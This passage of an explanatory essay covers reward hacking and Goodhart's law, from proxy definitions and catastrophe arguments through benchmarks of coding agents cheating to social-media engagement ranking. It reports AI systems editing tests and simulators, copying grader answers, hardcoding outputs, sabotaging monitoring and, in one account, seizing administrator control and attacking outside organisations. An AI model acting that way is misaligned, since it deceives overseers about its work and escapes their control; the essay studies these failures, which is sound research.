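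Neth suggests what he calls "chill optimization", which means using the best proxy available, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better proxy. This generalises the early stopping that developers use with reward models. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, stopping at the first sign of decline would leave G near 6.58, close to the maximum. The designer needs to know only whether G is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear long after the optimisation that caused it and G may fall for unrelated reasons. Somebody must also be able and willing to stop the optimisation, and an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to continue.

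### Two definitions of a hackable proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) tried to define which proxies are safe to optimise in reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses its actions by a rule called a *policy*. They call a proxy and a goal *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. If it gives a point for the attic alone, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Equal points for every room can also fail. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen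 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, but they are worth only 2.5.

If the robot can act at random, even the safe case is no longer safe. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that omits the kitchen ranks the first policy higher, giving it 0.5 points on average and the second 0, but the first is worth 0.5 to the owner and the second is worth 1.

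Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. An agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When M and G have different weights, a small change in those frequencies can nearly always raise one sum and lower the other. If the agent can use any policy, including those that act at random, the only exceptions are when M or G gives every policy the same score, or when M ranks all policies exactly as G does. The same holds among policies that score close to the maximum on M. But when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, as the robot did before it could act at random, less trivial exceptions always exist.

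This standard is very strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. They also point out that the definition counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing agent that could in principle score badly on dishes while solving climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition closer to what would worry a practitioner. It starts with a *base policy*, such as current practice or a model that imitates people, and requires M and G to be positively correlated in the situations that policy encounters. The proxy M is hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse on G than the base policy does. If we ignore the correlation requirement, Neth's proxy would be hackable compared with a base policy that achieves x = 3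 and y = 3, but not compared with one that achieves x = 2 and y = 2. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, it is hackable regardless of the starting policy.

The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with less commuting time. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop there for good, so the correlation in ordinary driving did not reveal the problem.

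### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. They write μ(s, a) for how often a policy takes action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less, and compare the trained policy π with the base policy using the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = average under π of (μ_π / μ_base − 1)

If r is the correlation between M and G under the base policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

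gain in G ≥ (1/r) × (gain in M − √((1 − r²)χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, G is guaranteed to improve only if M rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Training therefore maximises M minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions, not the situations that result, so it can miss the effect of small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost identical to the base policy, but it moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing the resulting situations.

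The table shows each policy's score on the goal in three simulators. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political downsides.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
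| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the wider penalty, the agent recovered most of the possible improvement in traffic and diabetes care, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic simulator. These figures are medians for the penalty strength that worked best. A team that can't measure G in full would need another way to choose the strength. The theory gives a value that depends on r, which the team could estimate by having people judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

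The guarantee applies only if the trained policy never does anything that the base policy never does, and it ensures only that the agent will do no worse, not that it will do better. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak against the worst goal that would fit the same correlation. They train the agent against that worst case instead, and report better worst-case results in all their test environments. Their method also doesn't cover situations that the base policy never reaches, because a correlation under the base policy contains no information about them.

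*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy can be corrected to produce a reward that is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

### The argument that fixed objectives end in catastrophe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows unlimited harm but doesn't show that it is likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. Their argument needs six premises:

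1. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings.
2. The objective scores only outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist*. An agent trained to copy people's actions has a different kind of objective.
3. The agent knows its surroundings and chooses whichever policy gives the highest expected score.
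4. The present is far better than a typical outcome that such an agent could bring about.
5. Knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, and which outcomes are possible has nothing to do with which are good.
6. Any particular outcome is unlikely to be achievable.

The fourth premise distinguishes incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A humanoid robot with random settings falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random score computed from its camera images might change the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two cases.

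From these premises, they calculate how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/a) × KL(v ‖ b)

*a* is the highest chance that a capable agent could achieve any one outcome, averaged over the surroundings it might face. *v* is the safety threshold, and *b* is roughly the value from maximising a random objective, plus an allowance for its variability. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *b*.

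The formula makes sense if we imagine a designer listing acceptable outcomes without knowing which will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible, the list needs about a thousand entries. The KL term is roughly the amount of information needed to identify each entry.

Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The objective rewards fewer outages and passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when protective equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent relaxes the thresholds that trigger a shutdown. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores improve, but the risk of a serious blackout grows. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures to list in advance.

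### How strong the premises are

The amount of information the formula requires depends heavily on the values of its variables. If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If any one outcome has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is a lot for a person to write but little compared with the text that developers use to train language models, some of which contains information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

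The fifth premise is the least realistic, because people's values do generalise. Anyone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups, where everything in a group is equally good. They argue that grouping barely helps if similar outcomes are about equally hard to achieve. But some groups, such as "the grid keeps running and nobody has tampered with its safety systems", cover a huge number of outcomes, and an agent could usually achieve one of them by doing nothing. If a few such groups captured most of what matters, *a* would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink to a few bits. The difficulty would then be to define "tampered with" so that a capable agent could not get around it, and the formula doesn't measure how hard that is.

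Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They restrict the agent by penalising it for moving away from policies that someone could choose without knowing anything about the surroundings or the designer's preferences. Under a mild condition, some combination of objective and strength of restriction does better than those policies, however little information the objective is allowed to contain. This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. The proof doesn't show how to find that combination, and a restricted agent also gives up some of the benefit that a more capable one might bring.

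*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares the outcome of deploying an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it, which is easier to apply. The value to people of the outcome without the agent is the *baseline value*. The paper defines a scale from there down to an *orthogonal value*, which is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the game Minecraft, the baseline value might come from a city that players have built over months and are still improving, and the orthogonal value from a random arrangement of blocks. Knocking over a vase moves the world only slightly down this scale, while destroying the city moves it most of the way. The scale doesn't work if the present is already worse than a random arrangement, which the researchers consider possible only in contrived cases.

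In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, because no objective fully captures what developers want, training never achieves the objective exactly, and nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. The argument is weak where it moves from an imperfect objective to severe harm, because if the errors are normally distributed, selecting harder on the objective keeps improving the result developers want. Their argument that people would lose control also depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different aims will seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. They note that some researchers dispute that this convergence is inevitable.

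Other critics question the assumptions about the agent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called the "dumb superintelligence" a myth. One form of this objection is that a system clever enough to reshape the world would also understand what its designers meant. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an agent that understood this would still choose whatever scores highest on its objective. But Neth notes that it is controversial to treat AI systems as maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns, and that such a model isn't explicitly maximising an objective. They leave open when such systems are safe, and whether updating the objective during use would avoid the problem.

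These disputes make little practical difference for a support desk, because a manager can read the tickets after a month and change the rule. They matter more for something like a power grid, where the first clear sign that the proxy has failed might be a blackout that nobody can undo.

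## Reward hacking in language models

Bad proxies are harder to find for developers of large language models than for a support manager, who can read the tickets. Developers combine many rewards over several rounds of training, so the source of an odd habit in the finished model may not be obvious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how a company traced one such habit to the reward that caused it.

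### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so the company started counting the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its metaphors and asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

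The creatures became much more common a few months later with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI checked where they were appearing. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did.

The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It compared the model's answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how often a creature raised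 an individual answer's score, or by how much.

The comparison also can't show that the word itself raised the reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted the reward to favour playfulness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plain word and score both versions.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also appeared without them. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to 0.04%. Developers also train new models on selected answers from earlier ones, so the new models can learn verbal tics from those answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data of this kind used to train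 GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding agent. The company doesn't report training a matching model without the reward, which would have been the most direct way to confirm the cause.

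A data scientist can copy most of this investigation:

1. Count the habit in each version of the model, and let users' complaints suggest what to count.
2. Split the counts by product, setting and type of user, and look for a group with a much higher rate.
3. For each reward, compare the scores of outputs with and without the habit on the same task. Then edit only the habit and score the output again.
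4. Track the habit during training, both where the reward applies and where it doesn't.
5. Search any training data that came from a model, and look for related habits.
6. Remove the reward and the affected data, then repeat the count on the next model.

### Passing tests without doing the task

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits. A model may exaggerate surface features that score well, such as length, mentions of goblins, or the flattery that ChatGPT users noticed in 2025. It may also make up reasoning for a guessed answer, exploit the blind spots of whatever judges its work, or tamper with the task's tools and tests.

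Tampering matters most for coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. The goal is a working program, and the proxy is a set of automated tests. An agent can pass the tests by changing them, finding the stored answers, or writing a program that handles only the tested cases.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's o3 on a task about speeding up the training of a language model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran o3 20 times with each of several instructions and recorded how often its first response included a plan to cheat. The table shows the rates, which Rogero reproduces.

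| Addition to the original instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Cheating stayed common whatever METR asked for. But with only 20 runs, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the table doesn't show that any instruction helped, or that asking for the intended methods made things worse.

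This task was an extreme case. On HCAST, a broader set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or at least 30%. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because the model could see all the scoring code, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

The o3 model often had enough information to identify its behaviour as unwanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

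These rates may be too low. To check its methods, METR searched a set of runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two ways. It inspected unusually high scores by hand, which revealed three cases of cheating, and it had a language model flag suspicious runs for people to review, which revealed four. Two cases appeared in both searches, so METR found five in total. If the methods miss cases independently, the best estimate of the true total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so both would have missed about one. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a team with more data could use the same calculation.

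*Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, found that o3 cheated in all ten runs of the training task. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. This is weak evidence because it relies on ten runs and an AI judge, but larger experiments also show that wording can matter.

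### What the later benchmarks found

For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. They told the models to follow the written task when the two conflicted, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems.

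The most lenient prompt told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests without changing them. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a lenient prompt, but 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. For o3, the strict prompt reduced cheating from over 85% to 33%. Wording made less difference on the realistic tasks, where a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

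Giving the model a way to stop work and ask for human help was more effective, reducing cheating on those realistic tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss, though some ways to cheat remained.

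*BAITBENCH (2026)* used tasks closer to a data scientist's own work. Its researchers gave seven leading agents machine learning tasks on artificial tables of data, and planted a way to inflate the score in each task. They judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Because every task had a planted shortcut, the rate in ordinary work may be quite different.

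*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that they could complete honestly. Rates of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that never cheated in those 75 attempts could still have a true rate of about 4%. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

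Making the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. In one task, o3 found the grader's answers in its workspace and copied them. When Thaman blocked access to that file, the same agent did the work. METR also recommends fixing the scoring code when developers discover an exploit in training, because punishing the model may only teach it to cheat less visibly.

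*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but agents using Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

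Large gaps were more common in bigger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings it grew. Teams that use coding agents should therefore hide some tests from them and have those tests combine features, as real users will.

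### Whether more capable models cheat more

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a similar trend, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. Cursor also had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend, with weaker models showing larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

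Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each benchmark counts. The impossible tasks count only successful cheating, so weak models that try to cheat and fail look more honest. The hidden tests can show a gap even when a model works honestly but can't make the features fit together, which makes weak models look less honest. In the invented example below, both models have the same tendency to cheat on impossible tasks, and neither cheats when building a program.

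| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to cheat on an impossible task | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds when it tries | 40% | 90% |
| **Measured cheating rate** | **20%** | **45%** |
| Visible tests passed by honest work | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden tests passed by honest work | 60% | 90% |
| **Measured gap** | **40 points** | **10 points** |

Training also affects how often a model cheats. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from example answers, cheated in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But the gap is one reason not to predict a model's honesty from its capability alone.

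There is less dispute that the most serious cases have become more elaborate. According to Rogero, OpenAI models used an internal software system to coordinate for over two months and eventually gained administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in July 2026, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, then attacked outside organisations, including the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. Training a model on episodes in which cheating succeeds can make it more likely to cheat.

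### When learned cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning in coding environments like those it uses for its products. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks.

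Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code without being asked to. The models then also gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Perhaps training strengthened a general disregard for users because that disregard made the insecure code more likely.

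Anthropic's most successful remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. A model that uses the exploit is then still following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen deceit or disregard for the developer. The developers remove the instruction before release. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

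Removing the instruction can also stop the cheating itself. *Countdown-Code (2026)* trained two small models with a sentence that encouraged an exploit, and the models used the exploit nearly 100% of the time. They almost stopped once the researchers removed the sentence. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites later research that found the technique only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

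Dubiński and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90. They trained another ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time once the instruction was removed. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%, and telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character also often brought the behaviour back.

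These experiments trained models on fixed examples, while Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts. A version closer to Anthropic's trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to give wrong answers. When that exact instruction was later given with unrelated questions, 11.6% of responses showed misconduct, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Similar or opposite instructions triggered none. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

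Mixing in good examples can hide the problem in the same way. After training on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chats, GPT-4o gave bad answers to under 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate was 25% when Dubiński and colleagues asked for the answers in a format that resembled code. A developer who finds cheating in the training data should therefore include prompts that resemble that data in later tests.

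### Learned habits or a search for reward

A model may cheat because similar behaviour scored well in training, without reasoning about scores, or it may work out what its grader will reward and act accordingly, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other.

| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
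|---|---|---|
| **Behaves as intended** | Solves a coding task without thinking about its score | Decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice |
| **Reward hacks** | Circles to collect bonuses, like the simulated racing boat | Fakes a test result because that should score higher |

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that a trained model pursues reward. Training uses reward to determine which behaviour to strengthen, and the model may never represent reward at all. The goblins fit this account well, because they spread to answers where the reward for the Nerdy personality didn't apply. A model that tracked what earned reward would have produced them only when using that personality.

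In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. But they found evidence that reward-seeking grew while OpenAI trained o3. They studied versions of the model saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They made two copies of each version of the model and trained each copy on thousands of fictional documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. This conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that its developers want the same thing.

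Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a task they could finish only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. An ordinary honesty test could therefore have made the late version look safer.

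Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence increased during training, while the balance between users, leadership and the law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two. The researchers then tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

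The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This result is hard to interpret because the original researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The method may have failed on Olmo, or reinforcement learning may not have made Olmo a reward-seeker.

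Theory suggests one reason models might differ. Suppose a model has 1,000 successful training episodes. If they all come from one kind of task, a habit specific to that task can be strengthened 1,000 times. If they come from 100 kinds of task, each specific habit can be strengthened only about ten times, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

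I think the two positions are compatible, because working out what the grader rewards is a habit that training can strengthen. The difference still matters when choosing a remedy. Varying the training tasks helped the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun, because the new levels separated the coin from the end of the level. Varying the tasks may not help with reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will get full marks on the new tasks too. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model to behave well may only teach it what graders check.

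## Optimising for clicks and other human behaviour

Most large social media platforms rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. A typical formula multiplies the predicted chance of each action by a weight and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals appear at the top of a user's feed. The goal might be a feed that people are glad to have read, with engagement as the proxy. The people who produce engagement see the ranking and respond to it, unlike an X-ray, which stays the same whatever a model predicts about it.

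### Clicks that come from impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put them out of reach. A host who goes only by what guests eat will refill the bowl either way. This would be fine if the bowl held salad, because people rarely eat more salad than they want to.

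Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only what the considered self values. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which they call moreishness, and the user then moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, it still wants another with probability *q*. Items are worth *v* on average while this interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and each one takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. For a user who visits at all:

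- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those that came after the user lost interest. Suppose q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1, so the user wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
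| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting, so the user quits. The platform sees sessions get steadily longer until the user goes "cold turkey". It can't predict this from session lengths, because better content could also make sessions longer. If the user wanted 19 items and p were zero, sessions would also last 19 items, but each would be worth 19 instead of 1.

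Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + p, the value of a session rises from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at p = 0.95, where sessions are longest. Reward models produced the same rise and fall. The platform in this model wants only to make users happy, so the harm comes from treating users' behaviour as their preference and would occur even without a profit motive.

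### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

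The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's or another political group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
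| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, yet these users valued the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. The users' choice of which accounts to follow can't fully explain the anger, since the chronological feed came from accounts they had chosen. The comparison may understate the ranking's influence, because people often follow accounts they found through the ranked feed.

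Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A second version ranked hostile tweets lower when tweets tied on stated preference. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. Both versions chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform choosing from millions might get different results.

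### How publishers and parties adapted to Facebook

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that start conversations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that product teams should now aim at "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on the site. In the official announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

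According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company was also motivated by a decline in comments and other activity. Its measure of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, so four long comments in an argument were worth more than 100 likes before adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

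That autumn, the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One list, about things white people say, had received 16,000 comments, many of them criticising it or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. According to an internal report from April 2019, the social media team of a Polish political party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

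These people had reasons to blame Facebook, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Nobody had a comparison group of parties unaffected by Facebook's change. Still, complaints from several countries were consistent, and Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the change had unhealthy effects on politics and news.

The data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of shares. Facebook removed it for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. An internal memo says Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely, but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI partly for users' well-being, but a drop in the metric could now block a change meant to protect them.

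Facebook also had a *holdout group*, a random set of users who kept the old ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new ranking raised the number of highly satisfied people by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after six months. These results don't contradict the publishers' account, because people in both groups saw posts from the same publishers and parties. If a party's posts became angrier, they became angrier for everyone, so comparing the two groups can't detect the change.

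Adaptation can also be more calculated. Cunningham and colleagues cite Facebook's 2019 finding that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted content that had already drawn high engagement.

### When a model's outputs become its training data

Clicks on today's feed are training data for tomorrow's ranking. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when using it changes the data that the model will later learn from. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data people produce when a company uses that model, and ℓ for the loss. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) defines a *performatively stable* model θ* by the condition

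θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

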